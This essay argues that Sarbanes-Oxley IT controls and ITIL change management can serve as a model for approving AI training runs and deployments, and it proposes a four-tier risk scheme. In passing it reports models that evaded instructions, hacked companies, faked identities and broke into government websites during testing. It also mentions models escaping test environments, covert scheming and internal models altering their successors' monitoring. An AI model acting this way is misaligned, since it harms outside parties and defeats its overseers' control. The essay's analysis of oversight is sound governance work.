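# Sarbanes-Oxley IT controls and change management as a model for approvals at AI labs

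## Why a financial reporting law governs software changes

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a United States federal law on the accounts of publicly traded companies. It makes chief executives and chief financial officers personally answerable for those accounts. It also requires companies to assess each year whether their internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes that give reasonable assurance that financial statements are reliable, is effective. Software now produces most of the figures in those statements, so the law has also changed how companies handle software. At a listed company, a programmer who wants to change a billing program normally needs a recorded request, another person's approval, a test, and someone else to deploy the change. AI labs make decisions of a similar form when they launch a large training run or change a model that the public uses. Whether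 similar approvals would work there depends on how the Sarbanes-Oxley regime works in detail and how it came to cover software.

### The scandals and the Act

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after restating several years of profits. Partnerships run by its chief financial officer had kept debts and losses off its balance sheet. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded some $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as assets. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. Senior people were behind the deception at both companies, and no programmer had put a false calculation into the ledger, so an approval process for software would probably have stopped neither fraud.

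Two of the four provisions that matter here require executives to certify the company's reports. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material untruth. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious deficiencies and any fraud by people with a role in those controls. Section 906 requires a second certification, backed by criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, and one who does so wilfully faces up to $5 million and twenty years.

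Section 404(a) requires management to publish an annual assessment of whether the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is effective, and section 404(b) requires the company's external auditor to attest to that assessment. The IT Governance Institute, a research body linked to the professional association for information systems auditors, stressed in *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004) that to comply with section 404, a company must have adequate controls and its management must also assess each year whether they work. In practice, this means keeping evidence.

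### How the duty reaches a programmer

The duty to control software changes comes from the rules and guidance beneath the Act, which itself contains no rule on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote rules implementing section 404 that require management to measure its controls against a recognised framework. Most companies chose the one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, known as COSO. An approval step for a software change falls under control activities, one of the framework's five components of internal control. The others are the control environment (roughly, the integrity and oversight at the top), risk assessment, information and communication, and monitoring.

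The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise auditors, sets the standards for the audit. Its *AS 2201* requires the auditor to use the same framework as management and gather enough evidence to judge whether any material weakness exists. A material weakness is a control deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility of an undetected material misstatement. A single material weakness rules out a finding that ICFR is effective, even if every published figure is right. Because a company can fail on its controls before anything has gone wrong, the rule is of interest to anyone trying to prevent a first accident with an AI model.

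A companion standard, AS 2110, covers how auditors identify risks. Its Appendix B lists information technology risks, which explicitly include unauthorised changes to programs, failure to make necessary changes to programs, and IT staff having more access than their duties require.

Neither COSO nor the auditing standards describe in much detail what a good control over program changes looks like, so companies turned to COBIT (Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology), a catalogue of IT controls. The IT Governance Institute took 12 objectives from COBIT, including "manage changes", and matched them to the PCAOB's headings. A 2003 draft had included more objectives, and many readers had objected to the number. The institute stated that neither the SEC nor the PCAOB had endorsed the result.

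The more detailed rules therefore have less legal force. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act binds every listed company but contains no rules for programmers, and the catalogue of specific controls is not legally binding. Companies follow the catalogue, or something like it, largely because an outside auditor has to be satisfied before signing an opinion. An AI lab that copied the catalogue without having an outside auditor would lack the pressure that makes people follow it.

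### From a program change to a reported figure

When an AI lab bills customers for each million tokens (fragments of text) that a model reads or writes, a metering program counts the tokens. A second program multiplies the count by each customer's contract price and deducts any volume discount, and the total goes into the ledger as revenue. This may produce billions of separate charges a year, which no accountant recalculates.

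Suppose the charges come to $2 billion a year before a 2% discount that the company owes its customers. A programmer who disables the discount, by mistake or on purpose, adds $40 million to reported revenue. The invoices and the ledger still agree because both take their figures from the same program, so a clerk who compares them won't notice the error.

An auditor follows the same chain in the opposite direction. The PCAOB standard calls for a top-down approach, in which the auditor starts with the financial statements, moves to the significant accounts and the claims each one implies (for instance, that the sales occurred and that the company valued them correctly), and then asks what could go wrong. For revenue, one answer is that the pricing program calculates wrongly. Testing a few transactions can settle whether it does, because the program handles similar transactions the same way.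 But the result holds only for the version tested. If anyone could have altered the program in August without leaving a trace, a test from March gives no assurance about December, so trust in the revenue figure depends on the controls over the program.

These are the IT general controls, on which all automated controls depend. They fall into four domains. Program development covers building or buying new systems, and program changes covers altering systems already in use. Computer operations covers the daily running of jobs, backups and repairs. Access to programs and data covers who can read or alter them. The domains depend on one another. Strict approval of changes achieves little if thirty programmers can write directly to the live system, and a company with tight access rules still has a problem if its operators can skip a nightly job unnoticed. The IT Governance Institute reported the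 PCAOB's view that such controls have a "pervasive effect". A weakness in one of them makes every calculation on the same system less reliable, including those that auditors have checked and found correct.

Companies differ in how they take a change from request to release, but the usual path looks like this:

1. Someone in the business asks for the change and gives a reason, and a ticket records both.
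2. An analyst works out what the change could affect and how risky it is, which determines how much scrutiny follows.
3. The owner of the system authorises the work.
4. A developer writes the code away from the live system, and a colleague reviews it.
5. Testers, often together with the people who will use the program, compare its results with what they expected.
6. A person with the authority to refuse approves the release.
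7. Someone other than the developer, or an automated pipeline that the developer cannot alter alone, puts the new version into use, and the team checks afterwards that it behaves.

These steps leave a trail called the change record. They follow the principle of segregation of duties, which splits a task so that no one person can both make a change and put it into effect unseen. The IT Governance Institute conceded at the outset that two or more people who collude can get around the controls, and so can managers who override them. Management override is a large exception, given how Enron and WorldCom fell.

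### Two decisions at an AI lab

The first decision to test against the Sarbanes-Oxley model is whether to launch a frontier training run, meaning one large enough that it may produce an AI model with new dangerous capabilities. The second is whether to change what a lab has deployed, which includes releasing a new model and smaller steps such as giving an existing model new tools, loosening a filter or opening a restricted version to more customers. Deployment changes are much like ordinary software releases because people can test the finished product. The approver of a training run has to decide before the model exists, using forecasts of its capabilities.

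Labs already make promises about training and deployment. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive Dario Amodei pledged that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Without an internal procedure for carrying it out, such a pledge depends on whoever is in charge of the next training run.

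Approval should first prevent accidents, in which a model does harm that nobody at the lab intended. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described a series of incidents during testing in which models evaded instructions, hacked companies, created fake identities and broke into government websites. If a lab's only checkpoint were at public release, it would have come too late to prevent these incidents, which is a strong reason to require approval at the training stage as well.

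Approval should also limit misuse, in which a customer uses a model that works as designed to cause harm. Anthropic named cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons in its prospectus, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported, and cited guardrails and trusted access programs as protections. Guardrails are also software and settings, and an employee can weaken them by changing a few lines. An approval process that covered new models but not changes to their safeguards would therefore miss much of the risk.

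Segregation of duties is most useful against an insider acting alone, such as a researcher who starts an unapproved run, trains a concealed behaviour into a model, or switches off a filter for one customer. This case most closely resembles that of the billing programmer. Approval steps cannot prevent some other dangers. Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) listed economic disruption among the four categories of risk in Anthropic's filing, and a model that had passed every check could still cause it.

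### Which labs fall under the Act, and for what

By December 2026 the Act applied to several frontier developers. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, and Meta had been listed for many years. Elon Musk's xAI had merged into SpaceX (Morningstar, *SpaceX's IPO filing*, 2026), which went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November, at an opening price that briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but the Los Angeles Times reported in September that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead. The four duties apply to the periodic reports of public companies, so a confidential draft triggers none of them.

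SEC rules let a newly public company leave both the management assessment and the auditor's attestation out of its first annual report. Executives must sign the section 302 and 906 certificates starting with the first quarterly report, although they may omit some of the wording on ICFR until the first assessment is due. The exemption from attestation lasts longer for "emerging growth companies", a status for issuers with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. SpaceX did not check the box for this status on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion is well above the limit.

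A pending reform could lengthen the wait. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the attestation only for "large accelerated filers", and allowing a company to become one only after it has reported for at least 60 consecutive months (*Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework*, 2026). The current period is 12 months, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, and the longer one would apply to new companies of any size. The table shows the annual reports in which each duty would first apply, assuming that both new issuers keep calendar fiscal years and that the value of their publicly held shares stays above the SEC's thresholds.

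| Developer | Position by December 2026 | First management assessment, 404(a) | First auditor attestation, 404(b), current rules | First auditor attestation under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta | Listed for many years | Already in force | Already in force | Already in force |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed June 2026 | Report for 2027 | Report for 2027 | Report for 2031 |
| Anthropic | Listed November 2026 | Report for 2027 | Report for 2027 | Report for 2031 |
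| OpenAI | Confidential filing only | None while unlisted | None while unlisted | None while unlisted |

Under the proposal, management would still have to assess its own controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Transformative Capital Markets Reforms*. But for about five years, no outside auditor would have to give an opinion on ICFR at Anthropic or SpaceX, two of the most valuable AI developers in the world. The law professor George S. Georgiev, who supports simpler categories in principle, objected in a July 2026 comment letter that the proposal separates lighter treatment from the reasons that had justified it, a company's small size and its newness. Anthropic and SpaceX illustrate his complaint because they are new but not small. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected timing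 for final rules on the agency's disclosure reforms.

Even when it fully applies, the Act covers only a lab's accounts. A change to the program Anthropic uses to count tokens for billing falls within ICFR, but a change to the model that produces the tokens generally does not, however dangerous the new version may be. Outside scrutiny of the new issuers has also focused on their accounts. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that one investor group pressed SpaceX on whether it should test xAI's assets for a loss of value, and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) examined why Anthropic had left its third-quarter results blank in October.

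Documents for investors do cover model safety. About 80 of the 261 pages in the draft prospectus that the Los Angeles Times described dealt with risks from the technology. Securities law requires a company to describe such risks honestly, but it does not require the company to have training runs approved or to show an auditor that the approver could have refused.

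## Sorting changes and training runs by risk

A lab that voluntarily set up such approvals would first have to decide which actions need one. Researchers at a large lab may start thousands of training jobs in a quarter, most of them small experiments, while engineers adjust the deployed products every day. Senior staff could not examine every job and change, and if they had to sign for them all, they would soon sign without reading. Auditors and IT departments have also had to choose what to examine closely.

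### What counts as material

Auditors use materiality to decide where to focus their scrutiny. An error in the accounts is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and many auditors start from a rule of thumb of about 5% of pre-tax profit. By that rule, if a disabled discount adds $40 million to revenue, the error is material at a company with a pre-tax profit of $500 million, where the threshold is $25 million, but not at one with a profit of $5 billion, where the threshold is $250 million.

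Under AS 2201, the auditor applies the same materiality to controls as to the accounts. The auditor can then leave out any control whose failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, and usually any control that duplicates another. The audit therefore covers the discount program but not the program that books meeting rooms, even if programmers change the booking program carelessly.

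When auditors find a weakness, the PCAOB has them judge its severity by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would miss a misstatement, and by how large that misstatement could be. They don't have to express the possibility as a percentage. Several minor weaknesses that affect the same account can together be material.

A lab without an equivalent has no principled way to leave anything out. Each team will decide for itself what needs review, or the safety staff will ask to see everything and fall behind. The top-down method does not depend on financial measures, and US federal auditors already use it for other purposes. Under *FISCAM*, GAO's manual for auditing information systems, they start from the objectives of the audit, which may concern an agency's performance, and work down to the significant processes and then to the relevant controls. A lab could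 start from the prevention of severe harm and work down in the same way.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules on AI, contains a possible threshold. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so it uses much the same two dimensions as the auditors.

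The $1 billion threshold is harder to apply than its accounting counterpart. A company generally can't overstate an account by more than the amount recorded in it, but the harm from a model has no comparable limit. The threshold is also too high to guide daily decisions if people apply it to damage already done. A model that breaks into one company's network during a test and takes nothing has caused far less than $1 billion of harm. By the auditors' logic the event is still serious, because the controls that missed it might also miss something much worse. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a proposed change leaves a reasonable possibility of severe harm that nobody would prevent in time.

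### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Materiality determines what the approval process covers. IT departments then decide how much scrutiny each change should get, and most borrow their categories from ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services that began in the British government in the 1980s. The official ITIL guide, quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, defines a change broadly as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. By that definition, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a lab gives its model) is as much a change as a new model.

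ITIL has three classes. The IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026), which governs the computers of the US tax agency, has typical definitions:

- A standard change is low in risk, follows an established procedure and has its authorisation in advance.
- A normal change goes through assessment and authorisation individually before anyone implements it.
- An emergency change needs faster handling, to resolve a serious incident or prevent a significant disruption of service.

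A change is not an emergency just because it is urgent. The *Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017) from the University of Central Florida's IT department does not allow the emergency route for a normal change that someone simply submitted too late for review.

Organisations subdivide normal changes because they vary a great deal. Metro State's *Change Management*, a university's guide, sorts them into minor, significant and major changes by risk and impact. According to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, the current ITIL guidance assigns approval authority by risk, correcting a common misconception that the previous version sent every change to a change advisory board, a group that assesses proposed changes and advises the person who authorises them. A fifth version of ITIL keeps the names of all the existing practices, although ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained*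 expected revised guides to them in the second half of 2026.

The standard class saves the most work, but a change has to qualify for it. Metro State requires a defined trigger for the request, tasks that are documented and proven, authority given in advance and, usually, low risk. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026), the documentation for a widely used ticketing product, adds that the change should be frequent and have a history of success. Vanderbilt University IT's *Change Management Process* (2021) sets out a procedure for qualifying a change. An engineer nominates a normal change that has already succeeded. The engineer's manager approves the nomination, and the change advisory board discusses it. If the board agrees, the steps go into a library of templates, and staff can then make the change without asking again.

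Brigham Young University requires board review for every new standard change but not for a low-risk normal change, according to its *Change Management*. Standard changes are supposed to be safer, but approving one covers every later use of its template, perhaps hundreds, while approving a normal change covers only one event.

A lab could give standard status to the weekly retraining of a spam filter with the same script, and to small experiments that stay within fixed limits. Frontier training runs could not qualify, because labs do few of them, each differs from the last by design, and there is no record of success at an untried scale.

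### How scoring works

The most familiar way to score a normal change is to rate the likelihood and impact of failure from 1 to 5 each, then multiply the two ratings. The organisation divides the possible scores, from 1 to 25, into bands, and might send everything above 15 to the board. Failure is less likely if engineers can test the change first. Its impact depends on the blast radius, meaning how many users and systems it would reach, and on reversibility, meaning whether staff can undo it and how quickly.

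Multiplying the two ratings can understate the risk of unlikely catastrophes, which matters a good deal for AI. The ratings are only ranks, so an impact of 5 may be far more than five times as bad as an impact of 1. Suppose a likelihood of 1 means a chance of one in a thousand and a likelihood of 5 means one in two, while an impact of 1 means a loss of $10,000 and an impact of 5 means a loss of $1 billion. A change with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1 scores 5 and has an expected loss of $5,000. A change with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 also scores 5, but its expected loss is $1 million. Both changes would go to the same approver, although the second has 200 times the expected loss.

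Some IT departments use a checklist instead. Vanderbilt asks how many users a change affects, how critical the service is, how many teams must take part, and whether staff can test the change and back it out. Each answer scores 1, 2 or 4. A total below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 is medium, and anything higher is high. If staff add the scores, as the bands suggest, a change is low risk only if it scores 1 on all four questions. A low-risk change needs the engineer's manager and the change manager. A medium-risk change also needs a technical review board, and a high-risk change must go before a meeting of the change advisory board. The recommended lead times are one business day for low-risk changes, seven days for medium and fourteen days for high.

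Adding up the scores can hide a single extreme answer. A change that staff can neither test nor easily reverse scores 4 on that question, but if it gets the lowest score, 1, on each of the other three, its total is 7, which is only medium risk. Virginia Tech avoids this by letting the highest-risk factor determine the overall risk. That method puts more changes in the upper risk bands, but it is the better starting point for a lab that fears rare and irreversible harm.

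### A scheme with four tiers

A lab could score each training run or deployment change on the four factors in the table below. The cut-offs are illustrative, and a lab would have to set its own from its records. "Last assessed model" means the most recent model that went through the lab's full tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Score | Compute, as a share of the lab's largest earlier run | Expected capability gain over the last assessed model | Tools and networks within the model's reach | Reversibility |
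|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | None | None | Deleting the result undoes everything |
| 2 | 0.1% to 5% | Small, in one skill | Tools in an isolated environment, or read-only web search | Rollback within a day, with few lasting effects |
| 3 | 5% to 50% | Clear, in several skills | The open internet or the lab's internal network | Rollback possible, but effects outside remain |
| 4 | Over 50% | May cross a danger threshold, or nobody can rule it out | The lab's own training code, model weights or monitoring | None |

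A change's highest score sets its tier, with two exceptions. Three or more scores of 3 raise a change to Tier 4, for the same reason that auditors combine weaknesses affecting the same account. Any change that weakens a safeguard goes to at least Tier 3, whatever its scores, because a change such as switching off a filter uses no compute and adds no capability, so it could otherwise score too low.

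The second factor compares a model with the last assessed one rather than its immediate predecessor because small improvements add up. If ten successive updates each improve a model by 3%, no single step is large, but the tenth version is 34% better than the one the lab tested. The top score in that column follows OpenAI's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has. The third factor is a proxy for blast radius, since what a model can reach limits what it can damage.

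| Case | Compute | Gain | Access | Reversibility | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ablation without tools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tune of a deployed model for customer support | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switching off a filter for one customer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Large reinforcement learning run with internet access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| First internal use of a new model | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
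| Publishing the weights of an assessed model | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers leave out one ingredient, such as a source of training data, to measure what it contributed. The model is small and stays on an isolated machine, and deleting it leaves nothing else to undo. The fine-tune is a short round of further training on examples of good customer service. It changes a product people already use, but the lab can restore the old version within the hour. If the examples also taught the model to refuse fewer dangerous requests, the safeguard rule would move the change to Tier 3.

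In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The run in the table uses perhaps 30% of the compute of the lab's largest earlier run, and the model practises on the open internet. The lab can delete the model afterwards, but it cannot undo what the model did to other people's systems. If the team moved the run into an isolated environment, its access and reversibility scores would each drop to 2 and the run would fall to Tier 3. This would give the team a reason to choose the safer design, which a threshold based on compute alone would not do.

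First internal use scores only 1 on compute because opening a finished model to employees requires no training. It reaches Tier 4 because of what the model may be capable of and what employees will let it access. Full testing beforehand would lower the gain score but not the access score.

Each tier needs a different approver:

- **Tier 1** needs no individual approval. Software checks that the job fits a pre-approved template and records it.
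- **Tier 2** needs a manager from outside the requesting team.
- **Tier 3** needs the head of safety, or another executive who has no responsibility for launch dates, after a technical review.
- **Tier 4** needs both the chief executive and a safety committee of the board of directors, and either can refuse.

Tier 1 corresponds to ITIL's standard class, and the other three tiers to subdivisions of the normal class. Emergency changes, such as withdrawing a model that is doing harm, need a separate approval route.

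### Weak points and remedies

Compute is the easiest of the four factors to measure. The lab knows the figure before the run starts, and the machines log it, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. But compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI says that further post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, can materially change the model's capabilities, and this work may need only a small fraction of the original compute. OpenAI also treats measured capabilities as a lower bound, partly because better prompting and software around a model can reveal more. OpenAI's governance framework depends on compute thresholds because the law does, but its older Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

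A cut-off expressed as a share also loosens over time. If a lab's largest run grows fourfold in a year, a job that was 8% of that run's size in January and scored 3 will be 2% in December and score 2, even though the job is the same size and better training methods have probably made it more powerful. A lab would do better to set its cut-offs in absolute amounts and lower them as methods improve. It should also add up the compute that successive jobs use on one model, since a team could otherwise split a large run into six small ones. With these changes, compute is a good trigger for review, because the software that allocates chips can block any job above a certain size that lacks an approved change record, including jobs for which the researcher never filed a request.

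The expected capability gain, by contrast, bears directly on danger, but it is a forecast, and the people best placed to make it want to start the run. At Vanderbilt, a lower risk band can save an engineer thirteen business days of recommended lead time, and the temptation to understate risk is much stronger at a lab racing competitors. IT departments address this by having other people check the engineer's classification. At Vanderbilt, the engineer's manager checks the type and risk of the change, and then the change manager, who runs the process for the whole department, checks them again. The IRS's *Change Management Process* (2026) assigns a coordinator to review the class and has quality assurance staff independently review change records.

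The second check matters more than the first because a team's own manager usually shares its deadline. At a lab, the independent reviewer should be able to raise a tier alone but should need the agreement of someone else outside the team to lower one. The lab can also keep each forecast and compare it with the capability it later measures. If a team underestimated the gain in eight of its last ten runs, the reviewer has good reason to add a margin to its forecast for the eleventh.

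Nobody reviews Tier 1 jobs individually, so mistakes there can persist unless someone samples the tier. Suppose a lab starts 2,000 such jobs in a quarter and 20 of them belonged in a higher tier. A random sample of 60 has about a 46% chance of including at least one of the 20, and a sample of 300 has about a 96% chance. If only one job is misplaced and it is dangerous, the larger sample still has an 85% chance of missing it. Random sampling can therefore show how often teams mis-score jobs, but it is a poor way to find a rare hazard. Reviewers should add to the sample the jobs that fall just under a cut-off and those with unusual access. They should also vary what they check, as the PCAOB expects auditors to do from year to year so that companies cannot predict the tests.

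A pre-approved class can also become riskier over time if the written steps stay the same while the thing they act on changes. For example, a lab might approve a template for running coding tests on new models with ordinary programming tools. Two years later, researchers could follow the same template with a model skilled enough to break out of the test environment, without violating any rule. The definition of a class can broaden too. Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management standard* allows a "low-to-moderate" risk change to count as routine, while ITIL's standard class is for low-risk changes only.

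When a standard change fails, Vanderbilt returns it to the board, which decides whether it still belongs in the class. This works for software whose failures are obvious, such as a web page that stops loading, but it would not catch the coding tests until the model had escaped. A stronger remedy is to make standard status expire on a set date unless someone renews it. For a lab, a fixed date alone is too slow. Every template that involves running a model should also expire when the lab finishes a more capable model, and whoever renews the template should have to repeat the original risk assessment.

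### Internal use as a separate class

Ordinary change management is least strict for systems that customers never see. At Vanderbilt, directors decide whether to use the process at all for test and development systems. This is sensible for billing software, because the test copy cannot send an invoice. It is less sensible for an AI model that employees use inside the lab, which may have access to more than any customer would give it.

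*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The report gives several reasons to expect weaker protection for internal deployment. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives employees a reason to want them off, and researchers routinely work with "helpful-only" models that never refuse a request. Labs also have less commercial reason to make a model safe before outsiders see it. And an internal model may be able to read the lab's code, use its computing clusters, and even alter the training or monitoring of its successor.

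Internal use can also last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and finished a voice model called Voice Engine more than a year before making it public.

Stix and colleagues concede that much of their account is speculative, because labs disclose little about internal use and there was no public evidence on what access internal models had. The argument holds even without proof that labs are careless, because internal use and public release expose different things, so a model with good safeguards for customers may still lack suitable ones for employees. OpenAI's governance framework partly addresses this gap. It covers external deployments, and it covers internal ones "in some cases" for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

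Stix and colleagues recommend testing for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend) before internal use begins. They also recommend tiered access for employees, a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal deployment, and a document describing the system before staff start to use it. In change management, the first internal use would be a controlled change with its own record, listing who may use the model and for what, which tools it gets, which safeguards are off, and how to withdraw it. Each later expansion of access or permissions would be a new change, such as moving from 20 testers to 2,000 employees. Letting the model commit code without a human reviewer would also be a new change, and it deserves Tier 4 by itself.

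Deciding when internal use begins is difficult. Researchers run a model many times during training to check its progress, and each of those runs might count if the definition is read literally. A workable trigger is the first time anyone uses the model for work other than testing it, or connects it to a system that holds real code or data. Tests that give the model tools would still need a separate score, because the incidents that Anthropic described to investors happened during testing.

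## Boards that approve changes and models

After a lab sorts its training runs and changes by risk, it has to decide who can refuse the risky ones. IT departments have long sent risky changes to a change advisory board, and the large AI labs now have their own review bodies. Surveys of software teams suggest that change advisory boards slow work down without preventing failures. If the same were true for AI models, these boards would be a poor example for labs to copy.

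### How a change advisory board works

The change manager usually chairs the board. Regular members come from the teams that look after servers, networks and databases, from security and the help desk, and from the business departments that use the systems. Developers and suppliers attend when the board discusses one of their changes. Most boards meet weekly or every two weeks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, held workshops for its *Implementing technology change*. Participants stressed that board members need enough technical and business knowledge between them to check a request from both sides.

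A typical meeting starts with changes that failed or that someone made without permission since the last meeting. The members then review new requests and the calendar of upcoming releases. Reviewing the calendar is the board's hardest function to replace, because teams often don't know each other's plans. The database team may plan to move a server on the night the finance team closes its books, and neither would know about the conflict until they met.

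Board members read the change request but seldom the code. According to *Change Management for IT*, a guide by the software vendor Splunk, a request describes the change and its category, the parts of the service it involves, and its likely impact and priority. The approver then weighs the business need, the readiness of the plan and the risk. A board working from the request can notice that a rollback plan is missing, but it would probably not notice that a programmer had disabled the 2% discount in the billing program unless the request mentioned it.

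In principle the board only advises. Metro State's *Change Enablement* says the board may offer expert advice on high-impact changes, while a designated "change authority" authorises them. Many organisations blur the distinction, and people often call the body a change approval board. The distinction matters after a failure because a single authoriser who went ahead against advice has to explain why, whereas the members of a board that decided together can each blame the others. However, the authoriser can ignore an advisory board.

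The change authority is the main addition in ITIL 4, which appeared in 2019. ITSM.tools lists four forms it can take: a delegated team, peer review for standard changes, automated approval in the software that releases code, and business stakeholders for high-risk changes. BMC, a software vendor, adds the chief executive, the board of directors, a customer and even a regulator. Practice has lagged behind this guidance. *The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, reported that a significant share of organisations still sent every change to the change advisory board, whatever its risk.

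### The evidence against external approval

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that now belongs to Google Cloud. In DevOps, the same people, or closely linked teams, write software and run it. DORA surveys software workers about their practices and about four results: how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail, and how long they take to restore service after a failure.

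The *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which DORA published with the software company Puppet Labs, compared teams that needed outside approval, for example from a board, with teams whose members reviewed each other's work. External approval went with much slower delivery, but it had no impact on the time to restore service and a negligible effect on reducing failed changes. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, drew on several years of these surveys. External approval again went with slower delivery, and also with slower restoration, and it had no correlation with the share of failed changes. Forsgren, Humble and Kim concluded that external approval was worse than having no approval process at all.

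DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) has the most detailed figures. Respondents whose organisations required an external body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", meaning that their teams released between once a month and once every six months and 46% to 60% of their changes failed. Only 12% of all respondents were low performers. If half of all respondents had worked under formal approval, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the other half. Most respondents under formal approval would therefore still have performed better than the low performers.

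The multiple of 2.6 combines speed and failures, because DORA used all four results to define its groups. When the researchers tested failures separately, they found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. The 2019 report describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which would mean that boards were associated with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the 2014 finding it refers to.

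DORA also suggested how approvals could do harm. If each release needs a slow approval, teams save up their changes and release them together. A team that makes ten changes a week and releases monthly puts out about forty at once, and when something breaks, any of the forty could be the cause. The survey data supported this chain from more approvals to larger batches and more failures. If the chain holds, formal approval should also have been associated with more failures, but DORA did not report that it was. Perhaps boards, by catching bad changes, prevent about as many failures as the larger batches cause, or both effects are small.

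### How far the surveys can be trusted

These results rely entirely on respondents' accounts of their own teams. For the 2019 survey, DORA recruited almost 1,000 respondents through mailing lists and social media and by asking participants to pass the survey on. DORA acknowledged that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with DevOps, whose staff may be inclined to blame a board for delays.

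The measure of failure was also coarse. Respondents placed their failure rate in a band, and the lowest band ran from 0% to 15%, so a board could have halved failures from 14% to 7% without changing anyone's answer. In 2014 the failure rate did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including the automated testing that DORA recommends. Since the measure did not clearly show a benefit from testing, it is weak evidence that boards have no benefit.

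DORA asked about practices and results at the same time, so poor performance could also have led to approvals, rather than the reverse. DORA observed that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Boards would then be most common where software was already unreliable, and even a useful board would look ineffective. Large companies also performed worse in the survey, and they tend to have both boards and old, entangled systems that are hard to change safely. DORA checked for the effect of company size, but the link between approvals and performance was among the weaker ones in its model. It was statistically significant at the 5% level, while most of the others were significant at the 0.1% level.

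The surveys do make a large, general benefit from boards unlikely. If sending changes to a board prevented most failures, several years of data should have shown some sign of it. Forrester also found no correlation between referring every change to a board and a lower failure rate. Yet in the same research, effective change management as a whole had some of the strongest correlations with reliable service, so the result is evidence against sending every change to a board, not against controlling changes. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) similarly found the most effective change management at firms that had automated their testing and made approval less rigid and less manual. Puppet sells automation software, so this finding calls for some caution.

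The FCA collected operational figures, which are better evidence than opinions, from 23 financial firms. It linked more than a million changes made in 2019 to the incidents that followed. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, even though major changes generally received more scrutiny. Firms sent these changes to a board because they were risky, so the higher rate does not show that scrutiny is useless. A more awkward finding was that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards worked more like flight control, coordinating changes without testing whether each one was sound.

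A high approval rate alone doesn't show that review is careless, because teams may withdraw or repair weak proposals before the meeting. But the volume of changes makes careful review hard to believe. The firms averaged 35,000 changes each a year, or about 670 a week. A single board that met for two hours a week would have 11 seconds for each change. If it looked only at major changes, about 57 a week, it would have two minutes for each. Large firms can run several boards, but they would need a great many to read every request properly.

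The FCA's figures only partly support DORA's advice. Firms that frequently released small changes had fewer incidents, as DORA would predict. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also did better than those with newer ones, and firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, though the sample was too small for the FCA to draw a firm conclusion from that result.

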